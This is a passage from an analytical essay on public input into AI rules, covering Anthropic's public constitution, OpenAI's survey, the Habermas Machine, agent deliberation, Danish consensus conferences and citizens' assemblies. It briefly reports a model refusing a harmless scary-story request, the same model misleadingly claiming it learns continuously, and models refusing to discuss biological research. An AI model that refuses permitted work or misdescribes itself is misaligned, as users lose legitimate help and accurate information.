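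The two models were equally capable. The Elo scores come from people choosing between the two models' answers, and a 22-point gap means the Standard model would win about 53% of comparisons on harmlessness. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the paper's abstract describes the models as equivalent.

The researchers measured social bias by asking the model questions without giving enough information to answer them, to see whether it fell back on stereotypes. The Public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including age, race and religion, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

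Another test measured how closely the models' answers to opinion polls matched those of different American political groups. Both models' answers were closest to those of liberals, and the public constitution didn't measurably change this lean. The Public model matched every group two to three percentage points less closely, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

Some of the models' answers show what can happen when people approve a principle without seeing it applied. At least 72% of each group must have agreed that AI should not be scary. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused to write one, while the Standard model began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. The public had also approved a principle about learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was "designed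 to continuously learn and improve". This was misleading because the model didn't learn from its conversations.

This is still one of the few experiments to trace public input through to a model's behaviour, and it shows that changing the constitution can change the model. It doesn't show that public participation was necessary, because a constitution written by Anthropic's staff with a clause on disability might have reduced bias just as much. The researchers also didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. The experiment included no deliberation, so it can't show whether deliberation improves the rules, though the researchers suggest that discussion among participants could produce "a more reflective public voice".

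### A thousand people rank OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's collective alignment survey of August 2025 started from examples instead of principles. The roughly 1,000 participants, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. The prompts covered parts of the company's Model Spec that reasonable people might dispute. OpenAI explained in a later post that reused the material that these parts included its rule against the targeted manipulation of political views.

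OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the company's own rules, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

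The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a ranker that guessed would score about 50%. The company also warns that it had previously trained the ranker on human preference data. Where the rules were ambiguous, the ranker may have relied on that training instead, which would make the document look closer to public opinion than it is.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want an assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent,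 but a person couldn't read the explanations of a million participants.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted a clarification that allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, according to LLMBase. This became the half of the rule on political persuasion that lets an assistant write a speech for Candidate X. The company refused to allow more tailored political content and put off a decision on erotica. Less than two months later it announced that it would allow erotica for adults, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The survey and commercial interest may both have contributed to that decision, and the timing isn't enough to distinguish their effects.

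OpenAI defends its refusals by citing the risk of mass political targeting and noting that participants judged each answer in isolation. Someone who approves of erotica for adults, for instance, may not have thought about children who use the same product. The reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intentions. These are good reasons, but OpenAI could have presented such considerations to the participants in a briefing and discussion.

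The company worked only on preferences that most participants shared. It says their disagreements are important because they reveal "value tradeoffs and cultural divides", but it left them to future research. So although OpenAI and Anthropic used very different methods, neither tried to work out a rule for the questions that divided people most.

### An AI mediator

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher of public debate Jürgen Habermas, is a system of language models that drafts a statement for a group whose members disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

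A typical group had five members, who never spoke to each other. Each privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes in an election and showed the group the top statements. Members ranked these themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and received new statements that took the criticisms into account. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

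In one experiment, the researchers added a sixth person to each of 75 groups to act as a human mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The experiment compared only initial statements, because the human mediators had no chance to revise theirs after criticism. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

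The criticism round is the most relevant part for dissenters. Tessler and colleagues gave each statement a minority weight, from 0 if it matched the majority's position to 1 if it matched the minority's. The first statements had a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group (29%), and the revised statements had a weight of 0.36. Participants preferred the revised versions about two-thirds of the time. A separate experiment ruled out a simple preference for whichever statement came last, because participants still preferred statements that used the criticisms to new statements written without them.

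Participants' own opinions, however, shifted on average towards the majority's position. The majority grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. In the first set of trials, the proportion of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, without any group statement, agreement didn't increase. The minority therefore gained some influence over the wording but lost some of its members. This shift may have happened because the majority had better arguments, or because people give way more easily once a text acknowledges their concerns. We can't tell which from this experiment.

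The researchers also ran an online assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine topics. For instance, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses and the machine doesn't check facts, so if a group shared a misconception, the machine would probably repeat it in a well-written statement.

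A group statement also still has to be turned into a rule. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a text because it fairly records what they still disagree about. On political persuasion, such a text might read, "Most of us would forbid tailored messages, but some of us think adults should be free to ask for them." Everyone could sign that, and it would treat dissenters better than Polis did, but it wouldn't settle what the assistant should do when the 41-year-old father asks it to change his mind.

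### Criticism of the machine

How the machine counts its predicted votes is a political choice. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that an earlier version could either weigh everyone's preferences equally or consider only the most dissatisfied member. Developers could also adjust the current system to give minorities more weight. They see this as an advantage because the counting method is explicit and anyone can inspect it. A human mediator's biases are indeed harder to see, but somebody still has to choose the method, and a minority would choose differently from a majority.

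Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason with each other freely. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't want discussion steered towards agreement. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Members in the Habermas Machine trials had hardly any relationship with each other because they dealt only with the machine.

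*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. This might be tolerable in a debate on prisons, but it would drive away many of the people most likely to dissent in a debate on rules for AI. The remaining participants would then reach agreement more easily because those dissenters were absent.

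An ordinary chatbot may not treat minorities as well as the Habermas Machine did. Language models' summaries often under-represent minority views, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*. Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed, so a company that only asked a chatbot to summarise public comments would omit the most important component.

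### Agents that deliberate for people

All these methods need people to read and write, which limits how many questions they can consider. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes removing this limit by having AI representatives deliberate for people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested how this might work for AI policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). An agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

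The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, first tried this with invented people. They had a language model write life stories for characters who matched the American population, and ran 1,000 deliberations on how to govern swarms of AI agents. Some of the resulting policies were inventive, such as protections for agents that report other agents' misconduct, modelled on those for human whistleblowers. But every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because the characters already agreed, whereas a thousand groups of real people would not all have agreed so quickly about anything important.

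To get some disagreement, Anthis and colleagues changed the task so that the agents had to divide a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another. The researchers measured each character's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that character wanted. If a character wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the match is 80 out of 100.

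Across 5,947 of these deliberations, characters had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or were based on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. Being more or less analytical made no detectable difference. These are poor reasons for one person's view to count for more than another's. People often complain that human meetings favor those who talk a lot and refuse to compromise, and here anyone could gain that advantage by adding a line to a prompt.

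The researchers then recruited 746 real Americans, who tried three procedures. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part in the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They considered the first two about equally fair. However, when participants joined the discussion themselves, the other members were four AI agents playing invented characters, so nobody in the study argued with another human. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split, but participants had just tried the agents and had to imagine the human discussion.

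An agent representing a real campaign worker could pass on what the worker said in an interview, such as that campaigns delete warning labels, but an agent playing an invented worker can contribute only what the language model already contains. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups failed because they didn't use facts that only one member had, and invented participants have no such facts to offer. Their agreement is also suspect, since Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's views as they debated. The model also limits which topics can be discussed, and 53 deliberations failed because models refused to discuss biological research.

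Simulation also can't provide losers' consent, because even if a company reports that simulated opponents accepted its rule, no real opponent has. Representation by an agent is better in this respect because a real person can read the result and object, but that person misses most of the argument. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they took part directly, a small but statistically significant difference. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

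Simulated participants might still be useful for testing a procedure before real people use it, which is how Anthis and colleagues found that long messages win. They recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. Enríquez and colleagues go further and argue that AI should help people deliberate without doing it for them, because the benefits, such as changing one's mind and understanding an opponent, depend on taking part.

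### Who asks the question and who has the last word

In each of these projects, a company or its researchers chose the question, the format and what to do with the answers. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, examined this problem in Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. They read the teams' reports and contacted representatives of six teams.

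The teams could choose their own methods, but most had participants vote on statements and used a mathematical procedure to pick out those with broad support. Moats and Ganguly attribute this to OpenAI's call for proposals, which required at least 500 participants, favoured online methods that could scale, and included an example based on Polis. One team said OpenAI preferred principles about what an AI should or shouldn't do. Participants therefore mostly proposed solutions, and had less chance to say what worried them or to ask whether they needed the product at all.

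In a small trial, Moats and Ganguly met a group of teachers in Kolkata and had them use ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected the teachers to object to Western examples, such as a sentence about a fox. The fox didn't bother the teachers, but one of them worried that if schools across the country used the same chatbot, students would learn to predict the questions. This was one informal session, but a survey about cultural bias would not have uncovered that concern.

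A few of the funded teams departed from the standard format. Recursive Public thought that emphasizing consensus too much would hide the range of opinion, so it grouped related statements on a map and treated them as the start of a negotiation. Another team, Case Law for AI, asked people to judge specific situations, such as what a chatbot should tell someone whose guest won't leave, and then varied the details. This is closer to how the persuasion rule works, since the hard part of that rule is deciding between a general speech and a personal letter.

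The results did not bind OpenAI. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who called such exercises "market research" because nothing is at stake. Many of the teams had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in their results, although most were happy with the experience and said the company hadn't interfered. Meta's forums face the same criticism.

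OpenAI presented the programme as a pilot and acknowledged in its call for proposals the danger of "participation washing", in which a company uses consultation to avoid regulation. It argues more broadly that it should keep control because it has to consider risks that participants can't see and rules that a model can't yet follow. A company that adopted every popular proposal would also be evading responsibility, since it would still be selling the product. The refusal to allow tailored political messages doesn't look self-serving, because allowing them would have pleased users and probably brought in business.

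These arguments justify a right to refuse particular proposals, but they don't justify letting the company choose all the questions or keep the result from participants. OpenAI admits that it never showed participants the final wording of its proposals to check that it matched what they meant, which would have taken little effort. As in the strictness example, when the company holds a veto, outsiders can change the rule only as much as the company will accept.

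Public input still plays a limited part in how OpenAI writes its rules. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, and it lists "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" among the ways it collects that feedback. It attributes most updates to public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in company policy, and new products. Anyone can compare the published versions to see what changed, but they can credit a change to the public only if they also know what prompted it. OpenAI did link its 2025 clause on political content for broad audiences to public input, though that clause relaxed a restriction, which is the kind of change a company finds easiest to accept.

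## Case studies of Danish-style consensus conferences

In a Danish consensus conference, lay people write the advice themselves, whereas in OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects the companies' researchers turned the public's opinions into rules. Denmark held more than twenty of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, on subjects including gene technology, infertility, teleworking and electronic surveillance. These subjects combined disputed facts with disputed values, as the argument about AI and political persuasion does. Researchers have had decades to find out what became of the advice.

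### How a conference works

The Danish Board of Technology ran the conferences. Parliament created the board in the mid-1980s to encourage public debate about new technology. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes an eight-day process spread over about three months. An advisory committee first oversees the choice of a varied panel, the briefing material and a list of possible witnesses. The panel, usually 12 to 16 people, then spends two weekends learning about the subject, writing its questions and choosing witnesses from the list.

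The conference itself lasts four days. On the first two days, scientists, officials, companies and campaign groups answer the panel's questions before an audience, and the panel withdraws between sessions to prepare follow-up questions. Members spend the last two days writing one report, which they present in public to decision makers. At some conferences, the witnesses may reply to the report, and the panel may then revise it.

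Organised interests can testify to the lay panel, but they cannot write or edit its report. A campaign consultancy, for example, could tell a panel on political persuasion why it wants to sell tailored messages. Hendriks interviewed more than 70 people with a stake in policies that lay panels had considered. Some resisted the role of witness because it reduced their control over the debate. Others accepted it willingly because they wanted to gain publicity, hear customers' opinions or defend their technology. Interest groups sometimes sit on the advisory committee. Hendriks says this makes the process more vulnerable to partisan influence but can also win the groups' support.

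In Germany in 1991–92, by contrast, interest groups carried out the assessment themselves. According to *Democratizing agri-biotechnology?* (Levidow, 2009), about fifty people, including open supporters and opponents, evaluated crops genetically modified to resist herbicides. The organisers let them discuss the crops' risks and benefits but not other ways of controlling weeds, which environmental groups wanted to compare. These groups walked out before the conclusions were reported, partly because commenting on long expert reports took so much of their time. Lay panellists are much less likely to leave, because they don't have to answer to an organisation's members or return to a campaign.

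### Medical origins

The Danes adapted the format from medicine. According to Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*, the Danish Medical Research Council borrowed the idea from the US National Institutes of Health and held its first conference in 1983, on the early detection of breast cancer. A panel of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives questioned a separate group of experts in public, then wrote a consensus statement overnight. The experts could correct only factual errors in the statement.

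That panel declined to recommend general mammography screening because it didn't find evidence that screening worked. The experts at the conference disagreed and were unhappy with the panel's statement. So the Danes had separated the people who testify from the people who judge before they thought of a lay panel. When they extended the format to other technologies, they filled some panels with ordinary citizens and added two weekend seminars to prepare them.

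Several years after the conference, Denmark still had no general screening programme, although Sweden did. This suggests the conference may have affected policy, but Jorgensen notes that many other factors influence health planning and that nobody had formally evaluated the conferences' impact.

### What parliament did with the advice

The Danish parliament has no duty to consider a lay panel's report. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied whether it did. He surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some in depth, and polled a representative sample of the public on their awareness of the conferences. He concluded that the conferences help elected institutions assess technology but can't replace those institutions, and that conferences are more likely to be effective where civil society is strong and articulate.

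Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, draws on Joss's research into thirteen consensus conferences. He credits them with influencing debate within parties and in parliament, and cites legislation that followed a 1989 conference on human genome research. However, politicians' own accounts are a weak measure of influence, because a politician who already wanted a law has reason to cite a citizens' panel that supported it.

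The clearest case is the Board's first conference, held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament accepted one of the panel's key recommendations and excluded animals from the national research programme on gene technology for 1987–90. The recommendation was specific and the decision matched it, which cannot be said of most of the AI projects.

But parliament was already moving in that direction. Levidow recounts that its "green" majority had voted a year earlier to ban the release of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. Environmental groups had been campaigning on the issue, some with public money, and the Board timed the conference to coincide with the parliamentary debate. The panel may have changed the outcome of the vote on animals, or it may have given an existing majority a respectable justification for what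 it already wanted to do. A draft of the research programme from before the conference, or evidence that particular members changed their minds, would help settle this. The same doubt applies to parliament's decision, after a 1989 conference, to oppose the irradiation of all foods except dry spices.

Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, are more sceptical, writing that it is very hard to find any recommendation that went directly into Danish policy, despite the format's international reputation. The more favourable accounts may differ partly because they also count indirect influence. After the 1987 conference, the Board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology. Levidow argues that this wider debate led Danish regulators to consider how genetically modified crops would affect herbicide use and farming in general,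 an approach that the European Union accepted in the late 1990s. That is plausible, but environmental campaigners spoke at many of the meetings, and they could have had much the same effect without a lay panel.

### Economists before a lay panel

In May 2003 the Board held a conference on environmental economics, which puts prices on things such as clean water so that officials can compare costs and benefits. Blok attended the conference and studied its documents for *Experts on public trial* (2007). The subject was politically contentious. A new government had promised "more environment for money", cut environmental spending and set up an institute to produce this kind of analysis. The institute was run by Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many people called an anti-environmentalist. Nine of the 19 experts who testified were economists. The others included natural scientists, political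 scientists, an environmental sociologist and a representative of a conservation group.

One of the main arguments was about the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce a future cost for each year until it arises. At a rate of 3%, damage worth 1 million kroner in 50 years counts as about 228,000 kroner today. At 6% it counts as about 54,000, and at zero it counts in full. The sociologist, who had experience with the economists' survey methods, proposed a rate of zero, knowing that this would make their way of comparing costs over time unworkable. The economists' answers showed how much they disagreed with each other. The economists treated the choice of rate as a purely scientific matter, but the panel was more worried that somebody could manipulate the rate to get a convenient answer, and it asked for an agreed rate.

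The panel's verdict was what Blok calls a "yes but". It accepted environmental economics as a useful tool if analysts always stated their uncertainties in public, other disciplines helped to design and check the studies, and politicians, not economists, set the goals. The report repeated some of the sociologist's testimony almost word for word. The Board's project coordinator told Blok that panel members had lost some respect for the economists because of their "inability to listen", while some economists complained afterwards that the citizens wouldn't listen.

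The panel was therefore willing to challenge a group of experts, but it didn't reject expertise. The sociologist and an internationally recognised natural scientist seem to have influenced it most, and it wanted other scientists, not lay people, to check the economists' work. Witnesses who spoke mainly about ethics had less effect, and Blok thinks they were easy to dismiss as vague. Blok had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he judged who persuaded it largely from the wording of its report. If the same holds for AI, a panel on political persuasion should hear from a critic who has built or tested persuasive systems, because a civil-liberties advocate might make an equally good case but have less influence.

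The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the report, which the project coordinator called unusual and disappointing. Blok attributes this to the government's existing commitment to environmental economics. The Board had also chosen to ask about the method's strengths and weaknesses rather than whether to use it at all, which probably made a "yes but" answer more likely. In 1987, by contrast, the panel reported while parliament was still deciding.

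### The duty to agree

The format requires members to agree, but outsiders can't see how they reach agreement. If a member gives in on the last night because everyone else wants to finish, the text will look the same as if the others had persuaded that member.

Some critics would drop the aim of agreement. Horst and Irwin quote Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who ask why consensus should be more useful to policymakers than an account of where people really disagree. Denmark's Council of Ethics, an expert body, already provided such accounts. It was supposed to give advice based on consensus but often couldn't reach it, and many of its recommendations also reported the members' disagreements.

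Horst and Irwin treat consensus as a political ideal with a particular history, without endorsing or rejecting it. They trace it to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig, who believed that ordinary people who talked together could see the common good better than the learned. This assumes that the people in the room already feel they belong to one community, and Horst and Irwin note that the ideal can seem exclusionary from other ethnic and cultural perspectives. The assumption is especially doubtful for an AI company whose users live in dozens of countries. A panel of 14 Danes might agree on how a chatbot should discuss politics because they share habits that users in India or Brazil do not have.

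Defenders of the format reply that a panel can agree without overriding its minority. Perko (2025) explains in *The Danish Consensus Conference* that members reach consensus by working towards a shared understanding, not by majority vote or negotiation. If so, a minority view is missing from the report because nobody holds it any more, or because the majority has adopted the good part of it.

This is a good account of what should happen, but it isn't evidence that it does. Organisers could test it easily by asking each member in private, after the report is finished, which recommendations they really support. Guston and his students did something similar when they interviewed the members of the first American panel seven to nine months later. Five of the 14 were dissatisfied with the consensus report. Guston quotes complaints that it contained "no real solutions" and that the panel had written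 it in a rush, but none that the group had silenced anyone. The main problem in that case seems to have been watered-down consensus.

Blok suggests thinking of these events as "expert dissent conferences", valuable mainly because they force specialists to disagree in public, where lay people can judge between them. Agreement among the lay people matters less on this view, and Blok thinks consensus may be too ambitious a goal for the most intractable controversies. A panel on AI could still question experts in public, but publish a minority statement or the number of members who supported each recommendation.

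### The first American panel

By 2005, organisers had held at least fifty consensus conferences in sixteen countries, but Hendriks found little evidence that they had much effect on policy outside Denmark. Museums, universities and advocacy groups ran many of them without any link to a legislature, and some panels reported after the decision had been made.

The first American conference, in April 1997, had most of these problems. Its subject was "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy", including internet access, the internet's use in education and the regulation of its content. A group of universities and non-profit organisations recruited 15 people from around Boston, nine through random phone calls and six through posters and community groups. Sixteen experts testified, seven of them from companies, and the project cost about $64,000.

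Guston and his students interviewed 37 people, including nearly all the panellists and experts. The interviewees' main point of agreement was that the panel had no actual impact on policy. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and government staff found the panel's four-page statement too broad to use. The organisers had told the panellists about upcoming legislative issues, but the panellists chose to discuss other things. Letting a panel set its own questions is one of the format's attractions, but here it made the statement easier to ignore. A snowstorm also kept a New York Times reporter away.

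Nine of the 14 panellists interviewed said they had learned at least something about telecommunications, and all 14 said they would very likely take part in another panel. But only four felt better able to influence public decisions.

The organisers also had to leave out an important step. In Denmark, the panel questions all the experts together on the second day, but the Americans couldn't afford to keep their experts for the whole conference. Sclove, one of the organisers, wrote in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy* that the process had worked reasonably well without this step, but regretted losing the chance to "play off expert witnesses against one another". That might have helped with the dispute over whether computers in schools improve learning. A member of the steering committee came away from the testimony believing there was no evidence that they do, and was frustrated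 that the panel still wanted every school connected. The panel may have had other reasons, or it may never have heard the experts debate the point.

Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe a later and larger trial, the first nationwide American consensus conference, which took place across three time zones. They regard it as a proof of concept and found the process compatible with American political norms. Their finding answers the worry that the format works only in Denmark, but feasibility was not the main difficulty, since Guston's panel had also been feasible.

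Organisers abroad also differed in how they defined the subject. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two 1998 conferences, a Swiss one on electricity and a French one on genetically modified food, and concludes that the democratic content of such events depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue. The German environmental groups had the same complaint. In a conference on AI, a panel asked "How should a chatbot label tailored political messages?" would probably write a very different report if it were asked "Should chatbots write tailored political messages?" instead.

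### The end of the Board, and the case for a panel on AI

In his 2002 New Year's speech, the Danish prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" that he said threatened free popular debate. Three weeks later his government published a list of expert committees to close. It included the Board of Technology, although the Board's best-known method was to have ordinary citizens question experts. The Board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin wrote, it had last held a consensus conference in 2005 and had no plans for another. The government dissolved the Board in 2011, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference* (2020), and a private foundation took over its work. The foundation can still hold conferences, but Hendriks had attributed much of their influence to the Board's close, regular contact with members of parliament, which a private body may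 find harder to keep up.

Nobody seems to have held a full Danish-style consensus conference on AI. The Norwegian Board of Technology has run a citizens' workshop on AI in public services. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports on an Australian citizens' jury of 30 randomly selected people. The jury welcomed clinical uses of AI as long as strong governance was in place.

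An AI company could afford a consensus conference. Hendriks put the cost at between $70,000 and $200,000, which is comparable to the grant OpenAI gave each of its Democratic Inputs teams. The company would find it harder to give up control, since a lay panel could choose a hostile expert, ask about the company's business model and publish a report that the company dislikes. The company could refuse the panel's advice, as the Danish parliament could, but it would have to do so in public.

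Panels are also slow. Hendriks says such an event takes six to eighteen months to prepare, and a company can rewrite its rules several times in that period. If a panel spent a year on the exact wording of OpenAI's persuasion rule, the company might well replace the text before the panel delivered its report. The panel could be more useful if it considered a question that will outlast several versions, such as whether an adult should be able to ask for political arguments tailored to them. Even then, the Danish record suggests that the report should arrive when somebody with the power to change the rule is about to make a decision.

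## Citizens' assemblies and what became of their proposals

Ireland's assembly on abortion reported when parliament was ready to act, and the country changed its constitution a year later. France's assembly on climate was backed by a promise from the president, but its members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Both are useful benchmarks for the newer assemblies on AI, most of which have produced proposals but few visible changes in policy.

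### Ireland: one clause and a referendum

In 2016 the Irish parliament asked 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider the Eighth Amendment. This 1983 clause of the constitution gave a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman and made nearly all abortions illegal. Parliament's resolution obliged the government to respond to every recommendation. The members met over five weekends, heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners from both sides, and voted by secret ballot in April 2017.

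Only 13% wanted to keep the clause as it was. In other votes, 57% wanted to replace it with a text that let parliament legislate on abortion, and 64% wanted the law to allow abortion without requiring a reason. Those 64% disagreed on whether the limit should be 12 weeks, 22 weeks or later.

A parliamentary committee then reviewed the results. It accepted abortion on request up to 12 weeks but rejected abortion for non-fatal foetal abnormalities, which 80% of the assembly had supported. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the constitutional change, and parliament passed the new law that December.

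Irish opinion had been moving towards reform for years, so the country might well have removed the clause without an assembly. The 12-week rule is easier to credit to the assembly, because many politicians had expected a much narrower one.

Judging citizens' assemblies by Ireland's abortion vote alone would be misleading. Less came of other Irish assembly proposals, which is partly why they are less famous. The 99 people who considered abortion also recommended fixed-term parliaments, which Ireland still doesn't have. A later assembly proposed replacing a constitutional clause about women's duties in the home. The government weakened the assembly's wording on support for carers, and about 74% of voters rejected the government's version in March 2024.

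### France: 149 proposals and a promise

President Emmanuel Macron convened the French Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text. They rejected a 28-hour working week and adopted 149 proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit that only about 60% of them supported.

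Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. He rejected three within days and accepted the other 146, but many of those later changed considerably.

| The convention's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ban domestic flights where a train takes less than 4 hours | Parliament set the limit at 2½ hours |
| Tax new cars that weigh more than 1,400 kg | The tax started at 1,800 kg |
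| Ban advertising for the most polluting products | The ban covered fossil fuels |
| Lower the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h | Macron refused |
| Hold a referendum on adding the climate to the constitution | The government gave up when the two chambers of parliament disagreed on the wording |

The first three rows show why people disagree so much about how many proposals survived. Ministers spoke of around a hundred measures carried out in whole or in part, which would include the flight ban. Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted only the proposals the government had adopted unaltered, and in 2021 put them at about 10%. Both counts can be accurate, but the stricter one is usually more informative for an AI rule, because the threshold is often the whole rule. A ban on tailored political messages that applied only to campaigns with more than a million recipients would technically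 adopt an assembly's proposal but leave out most of the cases the assembly had in mind.

Macron's promise was also weaker than it sounded, because he could submit a text to parliament but could not guarantee that it would pass. The Irish assembly had a single clause to consider, and voters made the final decision. The French proposals covered the whole economy, and each needed its own minister, budget and parliamentary majority. The main climate law passed during a pandemic, 14 months after the convention finished, which gave the affected industries plenty of time to lobby.

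### Which proposals survive

Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, tested whether governments pick the proposals that suit them. They traced 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and recorded whether the authorities had adopted, altered or dropped each one. Their statistical model separated the features of a proposal from those of its process and town.

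Proposals fared worse if they were costly, challenged existing policy or had little support within the municipality. These features mattered more than how the process was designed, although proposals did better when they came from well-run processes or from participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend part of a public budget.

So a high adoption rate isn't good evidence that an assembly was influential. An assembly could have every proposal adopted by asking only for what officials already planned to do. The fate of proposals that officials disliked is better evidence, though some expensive proposals are bad ideas and officials may be right to drop them. These were Spanish local councils, and many of the processes were open meetings instead of mini-publics, but the pattern fits what AI companies have done so far. OpenAI's clearest concession to public input relaxed a restriction.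 Large majorities wanted Meta to limit its chatbots to friendly companionship, which would cost it money, and Meta has not announced that it will do so.

### French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss university EPFL held an assembly on AI over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of these to resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. The weighting worked less well for people on the political right, who made up 11% of respondents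 and 8% of the assembly.

The members heard from experts and two members of parliament. They grouped their concerns into eight clusters with the help of a preference vote, then reduced these to five issues. Small groups drafted proposals on each issue, some addressed to politicians and some to society. The whole assembly debated the drafts, voted where it had to choose, and watched the organisers edit the text on a large screen. The summary gives the total as 20 proposals, but the final text contains 19, because one issue has only one proposal for society.

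Some of the proposals are fairly specific. One would "allow the author to refuse the use and modification of their work by AI". Another would create a label for human-made work, with an encrypted digital signature as proof. Two readers could agree on whether Switzerland had done these things, although the label would be hard to make reliable, since a person can copy out a chatbot's text by hand and sign it. The proposal to "tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI" is bold but omits the difficult parts: a rate, a definition of "lasting" and a way to tell whether AI caused a particular redundancy. Others are little more than headings, such as the proposal to "adapt and strengthen copyright protection".

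The assembly mostly proposed institutions, funding and education, including a federal AI office, an audit body and a task force on cybercrime. None of its proposals covers what a chatbot may write for a political campaign, although 77% of questionnaire respondents were very worried about deepfakes and disinformation. A new federal office could write such a rule, but the assembly would not have decided its content.

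The report contains no vote counts, rejected proposals or minority statements, so readers cannot tell whether the tax on job losses passed narrowly or almost unanimously. In an exit survey, 39 of the 40 members rated their satisfaction with the report, giving it an average of 10.4 out of 11. None rated it negatively, so there is no sign of a resentful minority, but members could be satisfied with the report as a whole and still oppose one of its proposals.

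One proposal asks for long-term funding for AI research and gives EPFL as its first example. EPFL's AI centre had organised and partly funded the assembly, and its professor Marcel Salathé gave the main introduction to AI. These ties raise a doubt that a different host would have avoided, but they aren't enough to show capture. Universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey before the assembly, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

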